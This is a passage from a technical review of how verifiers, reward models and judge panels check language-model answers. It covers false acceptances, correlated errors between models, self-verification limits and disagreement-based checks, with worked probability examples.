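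Real verifiers show both patterns. Iyengar used published solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and scores from Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers into one score. On MATH-500, with 4 to 64 candidates, the solution with the top Weaver score was correct 86% to 93% of the time, while selection using yes-or-no verdicts from language-model judges was correct about 81% of the time. On GPQA, the solution with the top Weaver score was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for selection using one judge's verdict on each candidate. These comparisons change both the verifier and the selection rule, so they don't isolate the effect of picking the top-scoring solution.

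A cleaner comparison comes from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Iyengar analysed 22 attempts by one agent at each of 492 issues, scoring each patch by a language model's estimate of the probability that it was correct. Submitting the top-scored patch beat accepting patches above any of three fixed thresholds, by 1.8 percentage points with one attempt and 4.4 with sixteen. Part of the advantage is that the top-score rule always submits a patch, even when none passes a threshold. To find out which rule suits a particular verifier, a developer has to test both on problems with known answers.

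Picking the maximum is riskier when a system does it repeatedly. In beam search, the model writes several possible next steps, keeps those with the highest scores and continues from them, so an early scoring error affects everything that follows. Dalal and colleagues tested beam search with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions, keeping up to four partial solutions. When the score was the model's own perplexity, the widest search left Qwen's accuracy unchanged and lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. When the score came from a reward model trained to judge reasoning steps, the widest search raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral. They didn't test widths above four, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reward model's gains would reverse in a wider search.

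Newer models also fall well short of coverage. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models, which each wrote 128 solutions per problem and then scored their own work in random groups of four. Across maths, code and puzzles, the accuracy of the top-scored solution levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing among eight of its own attempts at command-line tasks, levelled off about 9 points below. Scoring the candidates more times made the rankings more stable, but the models still consistently preferred some wrong solutions to correct ones.

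### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

A verifier's false-accept rate depends on which model made the mistakes it is checking. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 15 models, using each as both generator and verifier. The problems came from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. The verifiers wrote out their reasoning before each verdict.

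On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger generator. Even if it accepted every correct solution, its approval would multiply the odds that a solution is correct by at most 3.1 for the weaker generator and 1.2 for the stronger one, so its approval of the stronger generator's solutions is almost worthless.

Problem difficulty doesn't explain the result, even though strong models tend to fail on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every generator had gotten wrong at least once, and compared one wrong solution from each generator on each problem. The pattern held in all three subject areas and for nearly all the verifiers. It also held for two verifiers that reason at length before giving a verdict, though the decline was milder.

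The likely reason is that strong models make fewer obvious mistakes. Zhou and colleagues had another language model search nearly 99,000 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic errors in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. These flaws became less common as the generators got stronger. In the individual solutions they examined, a strong model might miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, so that each later step looked sound.

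Errors in the answer keys could exaggerate the trend. If a key is wrong, a strong model's correct solution is counted as an error, and a good verifier will accept that solution. Restricting the comparison to problems that even the best generators sometimes get wrong would make these cases more common. The study didn't measure how much wrong keys contributed, but a few of them seem unlikely to explain a fall from 68% to 17%.

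Fixed software tests show a similar trend. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, again using the original tests as the verifier and the HumanEval+ tests as the ground truth. The original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of wrong programs by GPT-4o. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the false-accept rate for its programs was 0.97. Stroebl and colleagues describe a wrong program that was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained no decimals.

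The 17-model result, which Iyengar presents as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, measures something different. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, which was higher for weaker models. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted, which was higher for stronger models. Bayes' rule shows how both results can be true. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 85%, and the tests accept every correct program. With Iyengar's two false-accept rates, 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's. The tests catch a smaller share of the strong model's errors, but it makes so few errors that its accepted programs are still more reliable.

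When a verifier gives scores, setting a separate threshold for each generator may keep it from accepting a larger model's wrong answers more often than a smaller model's. Iyengar applied 19 reward models to MATH-500 solutions by two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. With the same threshold for both, 16 of the 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar instead set each generator's threshold so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, about the number expected by chance. The reward models had given the larger model's solutions higher scores whether the solutions were right or wrong.

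This comparison involved only two generators from one family, so recalibration may work less well elsewhere. Recalibration also requires a set of answers from the new generator that the developer knows to be correct. Software tests have no threshold to adjust, and neither do yes-or-no verdicts like those in Zhou and colleagues' study. In all these cases, a developer who upgrades the generator needs to measure the verifier's error rates again.

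Verification can therefore help a weaker generator more than a strong one. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter solutions to 181 fairly easy maths problems, which reduced Gemma2-27B's accuracy lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. The gains were largest for weak to middling generators, which made errors GPT-4o could detect and still produced enough correct solutions for it to find. For the strongest generators, GPT-4o was hardly more useful than Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller verifier, because both missed most of the errors.

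### Correct answers that the verifier rejects

False rejections do less lasting damage than false acceptances when the system can draw another candidate. When it has only one attempt, they directly lower accuracy. In the SWE-Bench Verified data, the agent's first attempt resolved 32.5% of issues. When Iyengar submitted only patches with a verifier score of at least 0.5, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected 23% of the correct patches and the system had no second attempt. The verifier also held back some wrong patches, so the filter could still be worthwhile if submitting a bad patch is worse than submitting none.

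The best threshold depends on the number of attempts. The verifier with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.2 might have a stricter setting with τ = 0.5 and f = 0.02. On a problem with p = 0.3, the stricter setting raises the ceiling from 66% to 91%. But it lowers the success rate from 27% to 15% with one attempt, and from 61% to 54% with five. With ten attempts, the stricter setting does better, succeeding 76% of the time instead of 66%. Iyengar's planning method, which chooses settings from a small set of labelled examples, followed the same pattern on SWE-Bench Verified. It used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one from four attempts onwards.

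Some false rejections come from rigid checking. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that verifiers for maths benchmarks often recognise only some of the valid responses. Other false rejections arise when the verifier can't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers accepted correct solutions less often as problems got harder. They also found from GPT-4o's written explanations that it often worked out its own answer to compare with the solution it was asked to judge. On hard problems, 39.1% of its false rejections contained a mistake in that work. A verifier may therefore reject a correct solution because its own answer is wrong.

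This makes approval on hard problems even less reliable than the first example suggests. If the true-accept rate falls from 0.9 to 0.6 on the problem the generator solves 5% of the time, precision drops from 19% to 14%. A lower false-accept rate on hard problems would offset this, but the evidence for one is mixed. Most verifiers in Zhou and colleagues' study showed no clear trend, and the two that reason at length were worse at rejecting wrong solutions to harder problems. But the patch verifier in Iyengar's data was stricter on hard issues.

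### Using the verifier while the model reasons

A verifier that sees only finished solutions can't help if none of them is correct. Beam search brings it in earlier, but it commits to the highest scores and so to their errors. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, propose a compromise in which the verifier influences each step by chance rather than by strict ranking:

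1. The generator proposes a next step.
2. One model estimates V, the probability that the step is correct, and another estimates Q, the probability that a solution continuing from there will reach the right answer.
3. The system accepts the step with probability (V · Q)^α, where α sets how much it trusts these estimates. Otherwise, the generator proposes another step.
4. If the system rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random, favouring those with higher estimates.
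5. The process continues until the path is complete. The system builds five paths in this way and takes a plain vote over their answers.

The method includes Q because a step can be correct without making progress, for example by restating the problem. Suppose the generator proposes a good step 20% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time, and V · Q is 0.8 for the good step and 0.2 for the bad one. With no limit on proposals, the system selects the good step 50% of the time if α = 1 and 80% of the time if α = 2. If the verifier mistakenly gives a bad step 0.9 and a good one 0.8, strict ranking always selects the bad one, but this method still often accepts the good one.

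Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method with a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model as the generator and a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the verifier. The table shows accuracy averaged over five benchmarks in maths, science, common sense and logic, with the estimated computation for one MATH problem in trillions of operations:

| Method | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 47.9% | 2 |
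| Plain vote, 25 paths | 56.2% | 45 |
| Verifier-weighted vote, 25 paths | 59.4% | 253 |
| Best version of beam search | 60.7% | 217 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency, α = 10 | 63.1% | 290 |

The method beats the best beam search by 2.4 points, using about a third more computation. The researchers tried four values of α and the table shows the best, which makes the method look slightly better than it is, but the next two also beat every alternative, scoring 61.9% and 62.5%. The best setting still relies heavily on the verifier. At α = 10, the system is about three times as likely to accept a step with a combined estimate of 0.9 as one with 0.8.

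Beam search did much worse outside the verifier's own subject. The verifier, a reward model, was trained on problems from the same collection as MATH. On MATH, beam search using only step scores reached 77.4% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for a single sample. On science questions, the same search lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 44.8%, and it also did worse than a single sample on common sense and logic. In a smaller test with 100 problems per benchmark, giving beam search more computation eventually reduced its accuracy on olympiad maths and science, as Dalal and colleagues' theory predicts for a noisy scorer. Verifier-guided self-consistency was more stable and held up comparatively well when the researchers added random noise to the scores.

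The method requires training a model to estimate Q, using many sampled continuations. The limit of five proposals also matters more than the paper suggests. Even at α = 1, the system used the fallback in step 4 on about 46% of steps, although the paper calls it "relatively infrequent". Random errors in the verifier are easier to withstand than systematic ones. If the verifier consistently overrates steps that lead to one wrong answer, guidance will steer more paths towards that answer, and the final vote will count their agreement in its favour.

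## When the generator and the verifier share mistakes

Suppose two models solve the same questions separately, each is right 60% of the time, and their failures are independent. Both are right on 36% of questions and both are wrong on 16%. If they give the same wrong answer on 10% of the questions both miss, they share a wrong answer on 1.6% of all questions, so a shared answer is right 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.016) = 96% of the time. If they give the same wrong answer on 75% of the questions both miss, that share rises to 12% of all questions, and a shared answer is right only 75% of the time.

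Models also tend to fail on the same questions, which makes their agreement even weaker evidence. The table shows the effect of raising the correlation between the two models' failures from 0 to 1, where both fail on the same 40% of questions.

| Correlation of failures | Shared answers that are right (wrong answers coincide 10% / 75% of the time) | Shared wrong answers per 100 questions (10% / 75%) |
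|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% / 75% | 1.6 / 12 |
| 0.5 | 94% / 70% | 2.8 / 21 |
| 1 | 94% / 67% | 4 / 30 |

As two models' failures overlap more, the accuracy of their shared answers falls only moderately, because the models are also right together more often. The number of errors that a comparison misses grows much faster. If the models' answers match 75% of the time when both are wrong, and their failures are independent, comparing them exposes 28 of the 40 errors that each model makes per 100 questions. If the failures overlap completely, it exposes only 10.

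### False agreement

A yes-or-no verdict can be wrong in only one way, so two wrong verdicts on the same claim always coincide, and only the overlap of failures matters. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define false agreement as two models accepting the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is:

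p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. The formula is exact because it only rearranges the definition of correlation.

With error rates of 10% and 5%, false agreement is 0.5% at ρ = 0 and about 2.5% at ρ = 0.3. It can't exceed 5%, because the models can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes. By disagreeing, the less accurate model would expose 90% of the other's errors at ρ = 0 but only about half at ρ = 0.3. All these rates are fractions of false claims, so the share of jointly accepted claims that are false also depends on how common false claims are, as with the precision of a single verifier.

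### Whether a different model family helps

Developers often choose a verifier from a different model family, hoping it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets covering simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, logical inference and film reviews. To compare families, the researchers used probes that extract a verdict from each model's internal activations. They built some probes from the difference between average activations (mass-mean) and others by logistic regression.

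| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Choosing a different family lowered the correlation with both kinds of probe but barely changed false agreement, because in the formula false agreement also depends on how often each model accepts false claims. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, cutting ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the model from the other family accepts 25%, false agreement is 9.5%, which removes most of the gain. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and cutting both error rates to 15% would lower it to 6.8%. An accurate verifier from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family.

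The comparison is biased against cross-family pairs. Two families contained only one model each, so those models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both same-family and cross-family pairs, and the gap with mass-mean probes stayed at about one point. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer learns far more from testing a particular pair on labelled claims than from knowing which families the models come from.

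A verifier's model family may matter more when the verifier reads a full solution. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) paired each of 12 solvers with itself, with two other verifiers from its own family and with nine from other families. Verifiers were biased towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves and their own family. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own work and the most from a verifier of another family. A verifier was also more likely to accept wrong answers from a solver in another family if the two models tended to produce similar solutions.

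These results are compatible with those of Gorbett and colleagues, whose models had reasoning switched off and judged fixed claims that none of them had written. A closely related model's solution may contain the same mistake that the verifier would have made, and using fixed claims removes that link. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output. A dissimilar verifier is therefore probably worth using for reasoning paths, if it is about as accurate as a similar one.

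### How often wrong answers coincide

Published estimates of how often different models make the same mistake range from about 10% to 70%, and much of that variation comes from researchers counting different things.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, with 71 models on Helm and 349 on HuggingFace. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. Ding did the same on 46 GPQA Diamond questions with GPT-4.1 and three Claude models. Tan and colleagues took questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample and measured how often Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error.

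| Study | Questions considered | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | Both models wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues, HuggingFace | Both models wrong | 42% | 13% |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude | Both models wrong | 50–71% | 27–38% |
| Tan and colleagues | First model wrong in every sample | 9.6%, repeated consistently | Not given |

Tan and colleagues count a much narrower event, in which the second model fails on the question, gives the same wrong answer and keeps giving it. Suppose it fails on half of the questions, matches the wrong answer in 60% of those failures, and repeats that answer every time in a third of the matches. The event then occurs on 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.33 ≈ 10% of questions. A figure close to Tan and colleagues' is therefore possible even when wrong answers coincide as often as Kim and colleagues found on Helm. Llama3.1-70B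 is also much larger than Qwen2.5-14B and probably failed on fewer questions.

How often wrong answers match also depends on the type of question. Tan and colleagues used free-form questions, where a wrong answer could be almost anything, while Helm questions have only three wrong options each. Wrong answers matched less often on HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, although the rate was further above chance. Ding observed that GPT-4.1's confident errors on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, often had no single stable wrong answer. Wrong answers therefore probably match less often on competition problems than on multiple-choice tests.

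Models can still fail together when the format is open. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, put 79 GPQA Diamond questions to a pool of models, first with the options and then without them. With the options, at least one model was right on every question. Without them, every model was wrong on 10 of the 79 questions (12.7%), and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Guessing explains part of the difference, since some model in a large pool will usually pick the right letter by chance. Chen counted the questions that every model got wrong, whether or not their wrong answers matched. When the wrong answers differ, the user can see from the disagreement that something is wrong, but no selection rule can find a correct answer among them.

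Ding's result is the weakest of these. The three comparisons rest on only 12 to 15 shared failures each, and the excess over chance was not statistically significant for Claude Opus 4.7. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions, and the answer key may be faulty for some of those. If two models both gave the true answer to such a question, they would be scored as sharing a mistake. Kim and colleagues' much larger samples are strong evidence that errors coincide more often than chance, at least on multiple-choice tests.

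In their data, models gave matching wrong answers more often when they shared a developer and when they were more accurate, but which factor mattered more depended on the leaderboard. On Helm, a shared developer raised the rate of matches by about two percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by more than five. On HuggingFace, a shared developer raised it by almost seven points, and the same increase in accuracy raised it by only about one. Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. Two apparently unrelated models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

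Shared errors also distort the results when a judge model verifies answers by re-solving the questions and using its own answers as the answer key. Kim and colleagues found that such a judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked an answer correct whenever both models had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

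### A model checking its own work

The verifier most similar to a generator is the same model. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate query and, if it rejected the solution, tried again with its own criticism added to the prompt. The tasks were solving an arithmetic puzzle, colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points match, and planning how to rearrange blocks. A program could check every answer exactly.

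Self-checking made results worse on almost all the tasks, largely because GPT-4 rejected many of its own correct solutions. Results improved substantially when the exact program checked the solutions instead. Most of that gain remained when the researchers stopped giving GPT-4 criticism and repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer. The improvement therefore came mainly from reliable checking rather than from GPT-4's responses to feedback.

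GPT-4 is now a very old model, and training can improve self-checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that this training made even small models much more accurate at judging their own solutions, and that the skill carried over to other models' solutions. Later studies have found two obstacles to self-checking, one that arises while a model continues its own text and one that remains when it judges a finished answer.

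*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct an error in their own output but correct the same error when it comes from an outside source, such as a user. The paper calls this the self-correction blind spot and puts it at 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the blind spot averaged 64.5% over fourteen open models, and adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%, to about 7%. The models evidently could correct most of these errors but didn't without a prompt.

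A fresh query presents the solution as outside text, which should remove much of that obstacle, but the model can still be biased towards its own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on medical questions about images without telling them which model had written each answer. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, after adjustment for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were. A model may still hold the misconception that caused the error, or it may find answers in its own style more persuasive.

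Newer reasoning models often recheck their steps without being told to. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that about 85% to 95% of these rechecks confirmed what the model had already written, and concluded that models check too much. But a high confirmation rate reveals little about how good the checks are, because if 90% of steps are right, even a perfect check will confirm 90% of them. The share of wrong steps that rechecks catch would be a better measure of their quality.

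A model that consistently approves its own answers isn't necessarily more reliable. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. For example, a model might rewrite a question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, then try to solve it. On medical cases, the models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more physician-confirmed mistakes. Ten models are too few to establish why, but a model with a stable misconception would behave this way, since it would apply the same wrong idea when writing and checking.

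### Why repeated approval adds less each time

A developer might run the same verifier several times and return an answer only if every check accepts it. In practice, each check removes a smaller fraction of the remaining wrong answers than the one before, because the wrong answers that pass a check are mostly ones the verifier tends to accept. If the checks were independent, the fraction would stay the same.

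Suppose a verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers on average. Out of 100 wrong answers, 75 are obvious and pass a check 10% of the time, while 25 are deceptive and pass 90% of the time. After one check, 30 wrong answers remain, about 22 of them deceptive. The second check accepts 70% of those 30, leaving 21, and the third accepts 87% of the 21, leaving 18. If the checks were independent, each would accept 30% of the remaining wrong answers, leaving 9 after the second check and fewer than 3 after the third.

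Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, turns this into a general formula. Each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a check. If p is the share of answers that are correct before any checks, and the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share that is correct among those that pass k checks is:

p / (p + (1 − p) · mₖ)

Here mₖ is the average of αᵏ over the generator's wrong answers. As k grows, mₖ shrinks exponentially if every wrong answer has the same α, and more slowly if α varies between them. Han works through a case where half of the answers are correct before checking, a check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The last column of the table uses the same settings.

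| Checks passed | Correct, if checks were independent | Correct, with correlated checks | Chance that the latest check accepts a wrong answer that passed the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

After five checks, reliability is 95.3% instead of the 99.8% that independence predicts, so the failure rate is about 20 times higher than predicted. These numbers are synthetic, because Han chose the correlation and tested the method on simulated data rather than a real verifier. Reliability rises more slowly than independence predicts whenever some wrong answers are more likely to pass than others. A developer can measure the size of this slowdown by running a verifier at least twice on a sample of the generator's known errors.

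If the verifier always accepts some wrong answers, reliability stays below 100% no matter how many checks an answer passes. For example, if half of the answers are correct before checking and the verifier always accepts 10% of the wrong ones, the limit is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 91%.

False rejections can make extra checks harmful. For example, 100 correct answers might each pass a check 67% of the time, while 10 of 100 wrong answers always pass and the other 90 each pass 22% of the time. Among the answers that pass every check, 69% are correct after one check and 76% after two. The share then falls to 57% after five checks and 15% after ten, because each check rejects more correct answers but none of the 10 wrong ones that always pass. Han proves that reliability can rise and then fall like this even when correct answers are more likely than wrong ones to pass a single check. Han recommends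 adding a check with different weaknesses, such as another model family, a software tool or a new source of evidence.

### Panels of judges

A panel takes a vote among several verifiers instead of requiring them all to approve. This prevents a single harsh verifier from blocking an answer, but it also amplifies the majority verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. If six of eight verifiers would accept a wrong answer, one chosen at random accepts it 75% of the time, while a majority vote over nine calls, each to a randomly chosen verifier, accepts it 95% of the time. If only two of the eight would accept it, the panel cuts its chance of acceptance from 25% to 5%.

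Iyengar observed both effects using solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and verdicts from eight language-model judges. Each call went to a randomly chosen judge, and the system submitted one of the solutions that the majority accepted. The table shows the effect of raising the number of calls per solution from one to nine.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong solutions | Up 5%, from 50.7% to 53.4% | Down 25% in relative terms |
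| Acceptance of correct solutions | Up 3%, from 93.1% to 95.5% | Up 7% in relative terms |
| Success with 4, 16 and 64 candidates | Between −0.3 and +0.1 points | +1.2, +3.3 and +4.8 points |

Using nine calls instead of one did not help on MATH-500, where a third of the 11,015 wrong solutions passed at least six of the eight judges. It did help on GPQA. A larger panel improves precision only if it increases the acceptance of correct solutions by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones, and a small labelled sample is enough to check this.

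In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information a diverse panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the effective-votes formula introduced earlier gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 votes.

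All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. On 29 of those 51 they chose the same wrong label, so 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong. Independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but identifying that member requires labelled data.

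Mixing model families did little to make the judges more independent. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.9. Step-by-step reasoning also raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

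Some of these "errors" may be differences over how to label ambiguous sentences, since the human annotators often disagreed too, but ambiguity can't explain the whole result. Panels of ten labels drawn at random from the human annotators had 5.8 effective votes on the same items. The models also had only about two effective votes on RewardBench, which has a fixed answer key for which of two responses is better. Their majority was right 92.7% of the time there, so a panel can be quite accurate and still contain little independent information.

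For panels that check facts, *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes estimating when the judges are likely to miss the same false claim and checking their approvals in those cases against outside evidence. This follows the same logic as Han's advice, because a source document doesn't contain the judges' shared mistakes.

### Questions that defeat every model

The correlation between the errors of each pair of models doesn't determine how often a whole pool fails together. Chen proves this for any pool of three or more models. Suppose three models face 100 questions. In the first case, all three fail on 25 questions, and each fails alone on a different 25. In the second case, all three succeed on 25 questions, and each of the three pairs fails together on a different 25. In both cases, every model is wrong on half of the questions, and the correlation between any two models' errors is zero. Yet all three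 models fail together on 25 questions in the first case and on none in the second.

If every model is wrong on a fraction β of the questions, a rule that selects one of their answers can't be right more than 1 − β of the time. Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted a joint failure rate of 2.3%. In a separate pool of 18 models, all failed on the same 5 of 63 hard programming problems.

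The MATH-500 figure may be too high. The best single model in Chen's test scored only 83.6%, whereas the much smaller reasoning models in Althoubi's tests got about 95% or 96% of samples right. Chen's automatic grader may have marked some correct answers wrong, and any problem it always misgrades counts as a failure of all 67 models. But other data point to real joint failures. All 175 software agents in Iyengar's records failed to resolve the same 26 of 500 issues. On 38 of 128 MATH problems, two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, each succeeded less than 5% of the time. Splitting the samples between these two models raised the success rate by 1.6 points, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

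A low β leaves room for improvement, but a majority vote may not achieve it. In the three-model example without joint failures, 75 of the 100 questions are each answered wrongly by two models, and a majority vote gets all 75 wrong if the two wrong answers match each time. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, a majority vote was 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard test and 2 points less accurate on an easier one, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones.

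Mixing models worked better when they were about equally accurate. Chen compared three answers from different models of similar quality with three samples from the best single model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated samples, and the mixed group was more accurate by 2.7 points on average. On MATH-500, where different models' errors were more strongly correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

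## How disagreement is used as a check

If a question has one right answer and two models answer it differently, at least one model is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, and both may be. Agreement alone doesn't prove that an answer is right, because models can make the same mistake. Developers therefore use disagreement to decide which answers to check more closely.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a system for running many models on the same application. On a migration task, the researchers tried a second model only to save money. It disagreed with the usual model about one unit, which exposed the first wrong translation that had been accepted as correct. The paper adds that two different outputs can both satisfy a task, in which case disagreement is a reason to investigate but not proof of error.

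### How many errors a second model exposes

A comparison misses the errors that both models share. Gorbett and colleagues use the rate of false agreement, in which both models accept the same false claim, to calculate what share of the more accurate model's errors the other model exposes:

exposed share = 1 − (false agreement / lower error rate)

For the earlier pair of models, with error rates of 10% and 5%, comparing answers exposes 1 − 0.5/5 = 90% of the more accurate model's errors if the two models' errors are independent, and about half if the error correlation is ρ = 0.3. It exposes none of them if the less accurate model repeats every error the other makes.

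When Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the models' activations, the exposed share averaged 39% with one kind of probe and 43% with the other. With written yes-or-no verdicts, the median pair exposed only 3% of the better model's errors on simple facts, 16% on logical inference and 1% on film reviews. The models tended to answer "yes", and a model that accepts nearly every claim also accepts nearly every false claim that its partner accepts. Exposure was higher in the screenshot test described earlier, where a different model exposed 61% of GPT-6.1's misses.

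The checker's mistakes cause many of the disagreements. In the example with ρ = 0.3, the less accurate model accepts 100 of 1,000 false claims, the more accurate one accepts 50, and both accept about 25, so they disagree on about 100. If the more accurate model supplies the answers and the other checks them, about 25 of these disagreements flag wrong verdicts and about 75 flag correct ones.

The same happens when a second model checks answers by solving each problem afresh. Suppose the generator gets 90 of 100 questions right, and the checker gets 80% of those 90 right. The checker then disagrees with 18 correct answers. If it also disagrees with 7 of the generator's 10 wrong answers, 18 of the 25 disagreements are false alarms. A checker that got 95% of the 90 right would raise only four or five false alarms.

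Most studies of these checks report an AUROC instead of a false-alarm rate. The table gives a rough conversion, which assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Right answers flagged when catching half of the errors | Right answers flagged when catching 80% of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 33% | 66% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 46% |
| 0.83 | 9% | 31% |
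| 0.90 | 3% | 17% |

A check is also much faster if the second model only reads, because a model can read a finished text in a single pass but needs a separate pass for each token it writes.

| Check | Input | Output | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | The question | A second answer, which matches or doesn't | One complete solution |
| Cross-model perplexity or entropy | The question and the answer | A number | One reading pass |
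| Cross-model probe | The question and the answer | An error score | One reading pass by the second model, plus training on labelled answers |
| Complementary claims | A claim and its opposite | Contradictions that both models share | Twice as many verdicts |
| Comparing steps | Several reasoning paths | The step where they part | Several more calls |

### Cross-model perplexity and entropy

The cheapest of these checks uses the probabilities that a second model assigns to the generator's answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, proposed two versions. In both, the second model reads the question followed by the answer and gives a probability for each possible token at every position. With yₜ for the answer's token at position t, n for the number of answer tokens and p for the second model's probabilities:

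cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ ln p(yₜ))

cross-model entropy = −(1/n) Σₜ Σ_w p(w) ln p(w)

The sum over w covers the whole vocabulary. Perplexity is high when the second model assigns low probability to the generator's tokens, and entropy is high when the second model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

In Gorbett and Jana's illustration, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns that year a low probability. If the year were a single token with a probability of 0.02, the cross-model perplexity would be 1/0.02 = 50, compared with 1.1 for a probability of 0.9. If the remaining 0.98 went to "1941", the cross-model entropy would be only 0.10, because nearly all the probability would be on one answer. Entropy measures the second model's uncertainty, so it can miss a confident disagreement.

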